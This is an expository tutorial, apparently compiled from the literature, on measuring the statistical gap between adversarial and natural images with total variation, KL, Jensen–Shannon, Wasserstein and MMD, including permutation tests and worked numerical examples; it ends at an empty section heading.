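# Measuring the distributional discrepancy between adversarial and natural data

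## Natural data, adversarial data and how a difference between them is tested

Adversarial data are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a dog photo by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered photo "airplane". Natural data, which some papers call clean examples, are the unaltered inputs, drawn from the distribution the model has to handle.

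An adversarial picture looks the same as its original, but thousands of adversarial pictures may still differ statistically from thousands of natural ones. Researchers have tried many distances and divergences to measure this difference, and they use the results to detect attacks, repair attacked inputs and train more robust models. Discrepancy refers to any such measure.

### Attacks and the perturbation budget

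A classifier f takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. A loss function ℓ scores the answer against the true label y, with higher values for worse answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large, within a limit. That limit is the perturbation budget ε, and the inputs that respect it form the ε-ball around x. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, define the ball as every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The adversarial version of x is then

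x̃ = arg max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ in the ε-ball around x.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Gao and colleagues use budgets between 6/255 and 20/255. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes down to 1/255 and also tries other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, which limits the overall size of the change. An attack with too small a budget fails to fool the classifier, while a large enough budget lets the attack erase the picture's content, so the "true label" no longer means much.

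The definition doesn't guarantee an error, since the model may still label the worst point in a small ball correctly. Some experiments include such points in the adversarial data and others keep only misclassified inputs, which makes their results hard to compare.

For a neural network, attackers only approximate the maximum, and the standard attacks are different ways of doing so:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction of the loss gradient.
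- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the ball and takes many smaller steps.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) optimises a purpose-built objective that rewards misclassification, typically as one label chosen in advance.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks together, three white-box (with access to the model's internals) and one black-box (with access only to its answers).

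### One natural distribution, many adversarial ones

An attack applied to every natural input defines a map T that changes the input and keeps its label. If natural data follow a distribution P, the adversarial data follow a new distribution Q, called the push-forward of P under T. The probability of any set of labelled inputs under Q is the probability under P of the labelled inputs that T maps into that set. Goodfellow (2019) writes informally in *A Research Agenda* that the attack procedure "implicitly defines a distribution", one the model was never trained on.

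*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) considers all distributions that an attacker can reach by moving each input at most ε while keeping its label fixed. The attacker may move a point at random within its ball, so this set is larger than the set of distributions reachable by deterministic maps. The paper proves that randomness doesn't help the attacker against a fixed classifier, because some deterministic map already does the most damage possible.

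Their toy example also shows why there is no single adversarial distribution. Inputs are points on a line. Half the data sit at 0 with label −1, a quarter at −1 with label +1, and a quarter at 1 with label +1. One classifier, f₁, answers +1 to the left of −1/2; another, f₂, answers +1 to the right of 1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the natural data. With a budget of 1, an attacker can make either of them wrong on everything:

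| | Inputs with label −1 | Inputs with label +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural data | 0 (half) | −1 (quarter), 1 (quarter) |
| After an attack on f₁ | −1 (half) | 0 (quarter), 1 (quarter) |
| After an attack on f₂ | 1 (half) | −1 (quarter), 0 (quarter) |

The two classifiers have the same natural data, budget and error rate on natural data, but their adversarial distributions are mirror images. The adversarial distribution also depends on the attack. If the loss only counts errors, an attacker on f₁ can move the points at 0 anywhere between −1 and −1/2 with equal success, so two attacks that always succeed can produce different distributions. It depends on the budget as well, because no input in the example can reach a decision boundary if the budget is below 1/2. A description of "the adversarial distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the attack and the budget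 ε.

Clean accuracy is the share of natural inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. For f₁ they are 75% and 0%. Real attacks only approximate the worst point in the ball, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack can lower and which overstates the model's robustness if the attack was weak. Goodfellow adds that robust accuracy is averaged over natural starting points, so it is not the worst case against an attacker who can also choose the starting point.

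Adversarial training, the classic defence, trains a model on adversarial versions of its own training data. Each update changes the model under attack, which also changes the distribution of adversarial data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of problems in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives, treats adversarial training as one such problem because the model keeps adjusting to a shift that it causes. A discrepancy measured against a partly trained model therefore may not hold for the finished model.

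Researchers also do not all agree on where adversarial data lie. *On robust overfitting* (2023) distinguishes an "out-of-distribution view", on which they lie outside the thin region of input space that natural data occupy, from an "in-distribution view", on which they lie inside it but where natural data are rare. Its analysis assumes the in-distribution view. The question affects the choice of measure, because a ratio of two densities is zero or undefined where one of them is zero.

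### Four choices behind a measured difference

Two researchers can both report a discrepancy between natural and adversarial data but have measured different things, partly because a comparison can include the labels or only the inputs. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a difference must exist, because if the attacked members of a class followed the distribution that the model had learned for that class, the model would classify them correctly. This argument works for inputs taken together with their labels, but it can fail for inputs alone, which are all that a defender watching incoming traffic has.

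Suppose we drop the points at −1 from the toy example, so that half the data sit at 0 with label −1 and half at 1 with label +1. The classifier f₂ labels every point correctly. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move the points at 0 to 1 and the points at 1 to 0, and f₂ then gets every label wrong. Half the inputs are still at 0 and half at 1, so no test that uses only the inputs could detect the attack. This example shows that such tests can fail in principle, but it doesn't predict how they perform on more complex data such as images, and Gao and colleagues do detect attacks on image classifiers without labels.

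The comparison can also run on pixels or on semantic features, which are the activations of a trained classifier just before its output layer. The budget keeps x and x̃ close in pixels, but the attack is designed to change what the classifier computes, so it makes sense to look for the difference late in the network. Passing both populations through the same feature extractor can make an existing difference detectable with far fewer samples, and it cannot create a difference that the inputs lacked. However, the test then depends on one particular model, and the defender needs access to its internals. Zhou and colleagues assume the defender owns the classifier.

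A test on a batch of inputs can reveal that something is wrong with the traffic, but it does not identify the altered inputs, and the batch may mix natural and adversarial inputs in unknown proportion. A detector that scores inputs individually can filter them. Zhou and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, with the batch test as a monitor that triggers closer inspection.

The two approaches can also contradict each other. Goodfellow describes an attacker who submits unaltered natural images until the classifier makes an error, then keeps resubmitting the misclassified image. If the classifier has a 2% error rate and the attacker can make 10,000 submissions, finding an error takes 50 tries on average, and the error rate over all submissions is about 99.5%. Every submitted image is natural, but the distribution of submissions is very different from that of natural data because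 most of them are copies of one image.

Finally, one can compare the model's predictions instead of the data, using the probabilities it gives each label for x and for x̃. This measures the model's sensitivity more than any property of the data. For example, a classifier that returns the same probabilities for every input has a prediction discrepancy of zero, however an attacker changes the pixels. This measure suits training a model much better than detecting whether incoming data are adversarial, because in detection x is usually not available to compare with x̃.

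### The two-sample test

Any discrepancy computed from finite samples differs from zero by chance, even when both samples are natural. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding whether the discrepancy is too large to attribute to chance. The defender keeps a reference set X of trusted natural inputs from P and collects a query batch Y from an unknown distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The defender computes a test statistic T(X, Y), such as an estimate of the distance between P and Q, and rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold.

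The test can make two kinds of error. It can flag a batch of purely natural data, and the rate at which it does this is the Type I error. It can also fail to flag a batch that does differ from natural data. Test power is the rate at which it flags such batches. Gao and colleagues point out that power must be read together with the Type I error, because a test that flags every batch has perfect power. Researchers usually cap the Type I error at a level α, most often 0.05, and then compare tests by power.

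To set the threshold, the defender needs to know how T behaves when the null hypothesis is true, and for most statistics no usable formula exists. A permutation test gets around this by shuffling:

1. Compute T(X, Y) on the actual data.
2. Pool the two samples, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute T again. Repeat R times.
3. Take as the threshold the value that at most a fraction α of all R + 1 results exceed, with the original result included among them.

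If P = Q, and the samples are independent, the names "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and the original split is just one more random deal. It has no more than an α chance of landing in the top α of the results. (Independence is a real assumption, and Gao and colleagues doubt that adversarial data satisfy it.)

The same procedure gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. It is calculated as p = (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of shuffles and b is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

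Without the added ones, the p-value would be b/R. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes the Type I error rate too high. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, their formula gives b/R a true error rate of 2/21, or nearly 10%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and the conditions for the corrected version. The corrected test needs at least 19 shuffles to reject at this level, because with fewer, p cannot get down to 0.05.

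Shuffling is slow because the defender has to recompute the statistic hundreds or thousands of times. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) cuts the pooled data into bins and shuffles whole bins. For a broad family of statistics, the full test then takes about as long as computing the statistic once, with little loss of power.

More computation does not help a permutation test if the samples are too small. With two reference inputs, a and b, and two queries, c and d, there are six ways to choose which two go into the first set. If the statistic is symmetric, as any distance is, then T(X, Y) = T(Y, X) and only three distinct splits remain: ab against cd, ac against bd, and ad against bc. Even if the observed split gives the largest value of the three, a test that enumerates every split returns p = 1/3, so it cannot reject at 0.05 however much the adversarial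 inputs differ from the natural ones.

Phipson and Smyth give the number of distinct splits of 2n items into two groups of n as half the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. With three items per group, there are 10 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four, there are 35 splits and the smallest p-value is about 0.029, so four is the smallest equal group size at which the test can reject at 0.05.

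If the groups are unequal, the smaller one can be a single input. One query against 19 reference inputs allows 20 splits, so p can reach 0.05. But such a test has little power. As Grosse and colleagues note, one sample is far too little to estimate a distribution from, and the test can succeed only if the adversarial input is itself an outlier.

A rejection means that the batch differs from the reference set in some property that the statistic measures, but it does not prove that there was an attack. Zhou and colleagues say that a harmless change in the data can also cause a rejection if it alters the same properties, so the reference set has to represent the conditions in which the model runs. A p-value above α does not show that the two distributions are equal, since the batch may be too small to reveal a difference.

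The measured power of a test also depends on what the attacker knows. Adaptive evaluation means testing a defence against an attacker who understands how it works. For a two-sample test, that attacker tries to both raise the classifier's loss and lower the test statistic. Gao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues run such attacks on their own tests. The need for adaptive evaluation became clear early, when Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their abstract saying that later work had broken their approach with attacks that rely on heavier optimisation.

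## Total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance compared

A two-sample test can use any statistic that grows as two distributions move apart, but for adversarial data the choice of statistic can change the result. An attack moves each input a very short distance, but this can make natural and adversarial data almost perfectly distinguishable. Measures that compare probabilities are then close to their maximum, while measures based on distance stay within the perturbation budget.

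### What counts as a large difference

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Total variation (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and limits how accurately a detector can distinguish P from Q. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an input comes from P or Q, and a detector that knows both distributions guesses which. The lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2 (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*). Some authors use a version twice as large, which Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) call the L1 divergence in *DDAD*, a defence that detects and repairs adversarial inputs.

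The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two densities p and q, with natural logarithms:

KL(P‖Q) = average of log(p(x)/q(x)), for x drawn from P.

KL is large when P often produces inputs that are very rare under Q. It is infinite if P gives any probability to a region where Q gives none.

Both measures are f-divergences, which have the form

D(P, Q) = average of f(p(x)/q(x)), for x drawn from Q,

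where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL, f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives TV, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. Only the ratio of the densities at each point enters the formula, so it makes no difference how far apart the points are.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, also an f-divergence, compares P and Q with their equal mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

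The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a detector receives a natural or an adversarial example. If the detector gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no guess, its lowest possible average logarithmic loss is log 2 − JS. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses this relation to explain generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

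Wasserstein distances measure the cost of moving the mass of P until it forms Q. A transport plan pairs each bit of mass x in P with a destination y in Q, and d(x, y) is the distance between them in some chosen norm. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, give the definition for any finite order p ≥ 1:

W_p(P, Q) = min (average of d(x, y)^p)^(1/p), over all transport plans.

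W1 is the average distance moved under the transport plan that minimizes that average. W2 squares the distances before averaging, so long moves weigh more. W∞, the limit of Wp as p grows, is the length of the longest move under the plan that minimizes that length.

A small example shows how these measures differ. Let P have all its mass at 0, and let Q have 99.9% of its mass at 0 and 0.1% at 10. TV is 0.001. KL(P‖Q) is also about 0.001, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because Q gives positive probability to 10 and P gives it none. W1 is 0.01, W2 is about 0.32 and W∞ is 10. How much one stray input in a thousand matters therefore depends on the measure and, for KL, on the order of its arguments.

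W∞ is directly related to the attack budget ε. An attack moves each natural input x to an adversarial version x̃ at most ε away, and this mapping is a transport plan between the two distributions. In the norm that defines the budget, W∞ between natural and adversarial data is therefore at most ε, and W1 and W2 are no larger than W∞. Conversely, the attacker that Meunier and colleagues consider can reach every distribution within W∞ distance ε of the natural one. But random noise of the same size satisfies the same bound, so a small Wasserstein distance between pixel distributions doesn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise.

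W1 also equals the largest gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. If f can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the largest gap is twice TV. Measures of this kind are called integral probability metrics, and they differ only in which functions f they allow. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of inputs within and between the two distributions, is also an integral probability metric. KL belongs to a different family, the φ-divergences. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that, apart from trivial cases, TV is the only measure in both families. A property of KL therefore can't be assumed to hold for Wasserstein distance or MMD.

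### A Gaussian moved by a fixed shift

All these measures have simple values when P is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate and Q is the same Gaussian moved by a fixed vector δ. Let Δ be the Euclidean length of δ divided by σ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then

TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 and KL = Δ²/2.

The formula for TV follows from the best detector, which splits the space halfway between the two centres and assigns points on one side to P and points on the other to Q. The Wasserstein distance is the length of δ for every order p. Moving every point by δ attains this value, and no transport plan can attain a smaller one, because the mean has to move by δ.

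The table compares a shift of 0.1σ in one dimension with a shift of 8/255 in each of 3,072 dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and 8/255 is a common limit on how much an adversarial perturbation can change each one.

| | One dimension, shift 0.1σ | 3,072 dimensions, σ = 0.25, shift 8/255 in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.9995 |
| Lowest error rate of a detector | 48% | 0.025% |
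| KL divergence | 0.005 | 24.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.692 |
| W∞, largest-coordinate norm | 0.1σ | 0.031 |
| W∞, Euclidean norm | 0.1σ | 1.74 |

In the large example, each coordinate has a TV of only 0.05 and a KL of 0.0079. KL adds up over independent coordinates, so the total is 3,072 × 0.0079, or about 24.2, while TV approaches its maximum of 1. Although no single pixel is enough to detect the attack, a detector could reach the lowest possible error rate by averaging all the pixel values. Under P this average has a standard deviation of 0.25/√3072, or 0.0045, so a shift of 0.031 moves it by almost seven standard deviations.

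The same arithmetic applies to batches, because a batch of independent inputs is like one input with more coordinates. Given one draw from the one-dimensional example, a detector can do barely better than chance. With 1,000 draws, all from P or all from Q, KL rises to 5 and TV to about 0.89, and the lowest possible error rate falls to about 6%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that images are isotropic Gaussians, which real images are not. Suppose each pixel still has a standard deviation of 0.25, but a quarter of its variance comes from an overall brightness that all pixels share. The average pixel value then varies by about 0.125 from image to image, and a shift of 0.031 is easy to mistake for ordinary variation in brightness. TV falls from 0.9995 to about 0.10 and KL from 24.2 to about 0.03, while the Wasserstein distances don't change. Correlation can also make an attack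 easier to detect. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so an attack that pushes neighbours in opposite directions adds fine-grained contrast that natural images rarely contain.

Real attacks also vary from input to input, unlike a fixed shift. Suppose the data again follow the isotropic Gaussian, but a coin flip for each pixel of each image decides whether the attacker adds or subtracts 8/255. The mean then stays the same, and only the spread of pixel values increases slightly. TV is about 0.24 and KL about 0.19, although every pixel changes by as much as before. Actual attacks choose the signs from the classifier's gradient, so neither calculation predicts their TV, but the two calculations show that the budget alone doesn't determine it.

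When a defender compares features instead of pixels, the Wasserstein distance can increase, but TV, KL and JS, which depend on density ratios, cannot. For example, if the only feature is the sum of all 3,072 coordinates, the fixed shift changes it by about 96, whereas the shift measures 0.031 in the largest-coordinate norm of the original space. TV and KL stay at 0.9995 and 24.2 because the sum keeps all the information that separates the two Gaussians. A large Wasserstein distance between features can therefore come from the scale of the network's activations, so it should be judged against the spread of natural features.

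### Distributions that do not overlap

If P has all its mass at one point and Q at another, TV is 1, KL is infinite in both directions and JS is log 2. These values are the same however far apart the points are, while the Wasserstein distance equals the distance between them.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example with continuous data. P is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, and Q is uniform on the same segment moved sideways by θ. Each distribution is spread over infinitely many points, but they share none unless θ = 0. As θ shrinks, W1 shrinks with it, while TV, KL and JS stay at 1, infinity and log 2 and then jump to zero at θ = 0. (The paper's formula for JS leaves out the factors of ½, which would make its value 2 log 2. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through the same example with the factors in place.)

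If adversarial images lie outside the thin region that natural images occupy, total variation equals its maximum of 1 and the KL divergence from adversarial to natural data is infinite, whatever the perturbation budget. A defender can still conclude from these values that the distributions differ, but can't use them to rank two attacks by strength.

The problem is worse for a defender who wants to reduce the discrepancy, for instance by training a network that repairs inputs. Training follows the gradient of the objective, which is zero if JS stays at log 2 however the distributions move. The gradient can also be close to zero when the distributions still overlap. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that JS levels off near log 2 as two Gaussians move apart, even though Gaussians always overlap, while W1 keeps growing with the shift. In the 3,072-dimensional example,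 JS is 0.692, just below log 2 (about 0.693).

Adding the same random noise to both distributions makes them overlap. For two points a distance θ apart, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s changes the KL divergence from infinity to θ²/(2s²). But the divergence then measures the difference between the noisy distributions, not the original ones. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the noise used in image generation, around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, visibly blurs the pictures.

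### Which measures bound which

KL is the strongest of these measures and the Wasserstein distance (W1) is the weakest. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for distributions on a bounded space such as images, if KL goes to zero then so do TV and JS, and if TV or JS goes to zero then so does W1. Neither statement holds in reverse, so making the Wasserstein distance small doesn't guarantee that a detector will fail.

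Pinsker's inequality gives the first step in numbers:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For the one-dimensional Gaussian, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.05 on TV, and the true value is 0.040. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian the bound is 3.5, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1. The inequality can therefore show that two distributions are close, but it gives no information once KL reaches 2. No similar inequality bounds KL in terms of TV, since the stray 0.1% of mass in the earlier example gave a TV of 0.001 and an infinite KL.

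TV also bounds MMD. MMD relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If no input's score with itself exceeds C, then in the convention used here the bound of Sriperumbudur and colleagues reads

MMD ≤ 2√C · TV.

The proof pairs draws from P with draws from Q so that as many pairs as possible are identical, which leaves a fraction TV of the pairs different. Identical pairs add nothing to MMD, and each differing pair adds at most 2√C.

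The converse fails because a smooth kernel gives nearly the same score to inputs that are close together. For two point masses a tenth of a bandwidth apart, a Gaussian kernel with C = 1 gives an MMD of about 0.1, while TV is 1. For the shifted Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, MMD is only 0.07 when the kernel's bandwidth equals the typical distance between two natural samples, about 19.6, although TV is 0.9995. Data with a small MMD may therefore still be easy to separate with a different kernel or another kind of detector.

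### Estimating the measures from samples

The Gaussian calculations assumed that both distributions are known, but a defender has only samples. In high dimensions, all three measures become hard to estimate from samples, each for a different reason.

Estimating TV by replacing P and Q with the two observed samples always gives 1 for continuous data, even if both samples are natural, because two independent samples almost never share a point. Every shuffle in a permutation test also gives 1, so the test never rejects. More sophisticated estimates of the distributions don't solve the problem in general. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a theorem by Devroye and Györfi that for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution for which the estimated probability of some event stays wrong by more than ¼, however many samples the method uses. Consistent estimation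 of TV needs assumptions about the distributions, such as smooth densities.

A lower bound on TV is much easier to get. If a detector trained on labelled natural and adversarial inputs has accuracy a on new inputs, half of each kind, then TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 90% therefore gives a lower bound of about 0.8. Low accuracy doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might exist.

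Recent algorithms for TV solve a different problem, in which both distributions are fully known. *Total variation distance for product distributions is #P-complete* (2025), cited in *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (2026), places exact computation, even with independent coordinates, in a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. *Linear time approximation* computes an approximate value instead, and Avital and colleagues give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor in any dimension and reduces to a single equation. Pixels are far from independent, so neither result gives a defender the TV between natural and adversarial images.

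A large KL divergence is hard to certify from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that use N samples from Q to compute a lower bound on KL(P‖Q), and that are correct with high probability for every pair of distributions. It proves that such a bound can almost never exceed log N, even if P is known exactly.

Their argument starts by replacing a fraction 1/N of Q with P. The KL divergence from P to this mixture is at most log N, however large KL(P‖Q) was. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from P, in which case they look exactly like draws from Q. A method that reported a divergence above log N for Q would therefore also do so too often for the mixture, whose true divergence is at most log N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019)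 states the corresponding result for when both distributions are known only through samples.

With 10,000 samples the limit is 9.2. A defender would need about 30 billion samples to certify the value of 24.2 from the Gaussian example. The limit applies only to guarantees that assume nothing about the distributions. A defender who knows that the data are Gaussian with a common σ can estimate the shift from far fewer samples and use the formula to calculate KL. McAllester and Stratos also recommend an estimator of mutual information (a special case of KL) that has no such guarantee but did well in their experiments. KL is easy to compute when the two distributions are a classifier's predictions for x and x̃, because these are short lists of known positive probabilities.

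The empirical Wasserstein distance converges to the true one, but slowly. Weed and Bach cite a result by Dudley that for data with a density in d dimensions, the W1 distance between a distribution and n samples from it shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error in 3,072 dimensions takes 2^3072 times as many samples. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Even with an intrinsic dimension of 20, though, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. Convergence can be faster at small sample sizes than at large ones.

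In the Gaussian example, two independent draws from P typically lie 19.6 apart in Euclidean distance, so the empirical Wasserstein distance between two natural samples of any practical size is around 19, although the true distance is 0. Moving one sample by the adversarial shift, of length 1.74, increases the typical separation only to 19.7. A permutation test on this statistic is still valid because the shuffled samples have the same bias, but it has to detect a small change in a large number.

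Computing the Wasserstein distance is also slow, since an exact solution requires finding the best matching between the two samples. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by training a network to approximate f in the second form of W1. They limit the slope of f by clipping the network's weights, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The resulting estimate is at best the Wasserstein distance times an unknown constant.

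MMD avoids most of these difficulties. Its estimate is an average of kernel scores, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. However, as the dimension grows, the MMD itself may fall below the error. Their paper includes a formula for the MMD between two Gaussians. If both have variance 2, their means differ by 1 in every coordinate, and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, then going from 1 dimension to 50 raises TV from 0.28 to 0.99 but lowers MMD from 0.29 to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, far too small to measure. The choice of kernel therefore matters at least as much as the convergence rate.

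Unlike the other measures, squared MMD has an unbiased estimator, one that is correct on average at any sample size. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that distances such as W1 have none. For example, for two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, both TV and W1 equal |p − q|. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of flips is a polynomial in p and q, but |p − q| is not a polynomial because it has a kink at p = q. KL and JS are not polynomials either, because they contain logarithms. Squared MMD is a polynomial in p and q, so this obstacle does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues say they use the L1 divergence in theory but MMD in practice because the L1 divergence has no unbiased estimator. They attribute this to the difficulty of approximating a maximum over all events from finite samples, but that difficulty affects accuracy, whereas bias is unavoidable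 because of the kink.

### A different quantity with the same name

Some papers on adversarial examples use "Wasserstein distance" for a distance between two individual images. They treat brightness as mass spread over the pixel grid and measure how far that mass has to move to turn one image into the other. This distance is an alternative to a norm for setting the perturbation budget, and it does not measure the discrepancy between data distributions. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel produces only a small distance, although it can change many pixel values a great deal. If the images are first scaled to the same total brightness, as the method usually requires, doubling every pixel value produces a distance of zero.

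In the table below, n is the number of samples from each distribution. The column on unbiased estimators covers the case where the form of the distributions is unknown.

| Measure | Metric? | Needs overlapping support? | Unbiased estimator? | Cost | Main use with adversarial data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | Yes | Yes, otherwise always 1 | No | No general estimator; a trained detector gives a lower bound | Limits on detection and bounds on adversarial error |
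| KL divergence | No | Yes, otherwise infinite | No | Trivial for predictions; needs a density model or trained network for images | Comparing predictions on natural and perturbed inputs |
| Jensen–Shannon | No, but its square root is | Yes, otherwise always log 2 | No | Training a detector | Training features that a detector cannot tell apart |
| W1 and W2 | Yes | No | No | About n³ for an exact solution | Defining nearby distributions for robust training |
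| W∞ | Yes | No | No | Between n² and n³ | Describing every attack within a budget |
| MMD | Yes, with a suitable kernel | No | Yes, for its square | About n² | Testing batches and training networks that repair inputs |

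## Maximum mean discrepancy and its first uses on adversarial images

A defender can compute MMD using only a score for how similar two inputs are, without estimating probabilities. This made MMD an early choice for testing whether a batch of inputs is adversarial. In 2017 an MMD test detected most attacks on handwritten digits, but the same kind of test later failed on small colour photographs.

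### From a kernel to a distance

The kernel k(x, y) that supplies this score must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that every input x has a feature vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2b²)),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth b controls how fast it falls.

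Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the mean embedding of a distribution P as the average feature vector of an input drawn from P. The mean embedding is also a function, whose value at a point t is the average similarity between t and a draw from P:

μ_P(t) = average of k(x, t), for x drawn from P.

MMD is the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ between two mean embeddings. Multiplying out the square gives

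MMD²(P, Q) = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one.

The witness function of Gretton and colleagues is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t) and shows where the two distributions differ. They plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative at the Laplace distribution's sharper peak and in its heavier tails.

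With some kernels, MMD can't detect certain differences between distributions. If k(x, y) = xy, the mean embedding keeps only the mean of the distribution, so MMD is zero for any two distributions with equal means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also captures the variance, but no higher moments. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so MMD is zero only when P = Q.

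The proof for inputs with bounded values, such as images, relies on the fact that two distributions are equal if every continuous function has the same average under both. If MMD is zero, every function in the Gaussian kernel's function space has the same average under P and Q. For any e > 0, every continuous function is within e of some function in that space, so its averages under P and Q differ by at most 2e. Since e can be as small as we like, the two averages are equal.

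But the kernel doesn't give all differences equal weight. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) write squared MMD as a weighted sum over frequencies, where each term is the squared difference between the Fourier transforms of P and Q at that frequency. For the Gaussian kernel, the weight is positive at every frequency w but proportional to exp(−b²‖w‖²/2), where b is the bandwidth. A difference that repeats once per bandwidth gets about 3 billionths of the largest weight. It still makes MMD positive, but detecting it would take an unrealistically large sample.

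### A calculation with four numbers

Given m inputs from P and n from Q, replacing the averages with sample averages gives the unbiased estimate

(1/(m(m − 1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j, because an input's similarity to itself gives no information about the distribution it came from. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes the resulting estimate as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance.

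Take the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), which has bandwidth 1. Within each sample the two numbers are 1 apart, so both within-sample averages are exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The four cross pairs are:

| | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |

Their average is 0.222, and the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769.

Other versions of the estimate give different values for the same four numbers. For samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues also give a slightly simpler formula that leaves out the cross pairs with i = j. Here it drops (0, 2) and (1, 3) and gives 0.595. It is also unbiased, but it depends on the order of the data, and listing the second sample as 3, 2 gives 0.942. A third version keeps every pair, including each input with itself, and gives 1.162. It is biased upwards, but *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes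 that it converges to the true value as the samples grow.

An unbiased estimate of a quantity that can be zero must sometimes be negative. Shuffling the four numbers into {0, 3} and {1, 2} gives an estimate of −0.124, and shuffling them into {0, 2} and {1, 3} gives −0.645. The original split gives the largest estimate, but with only three distinct splits the permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/3.

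### What decides the power of the test

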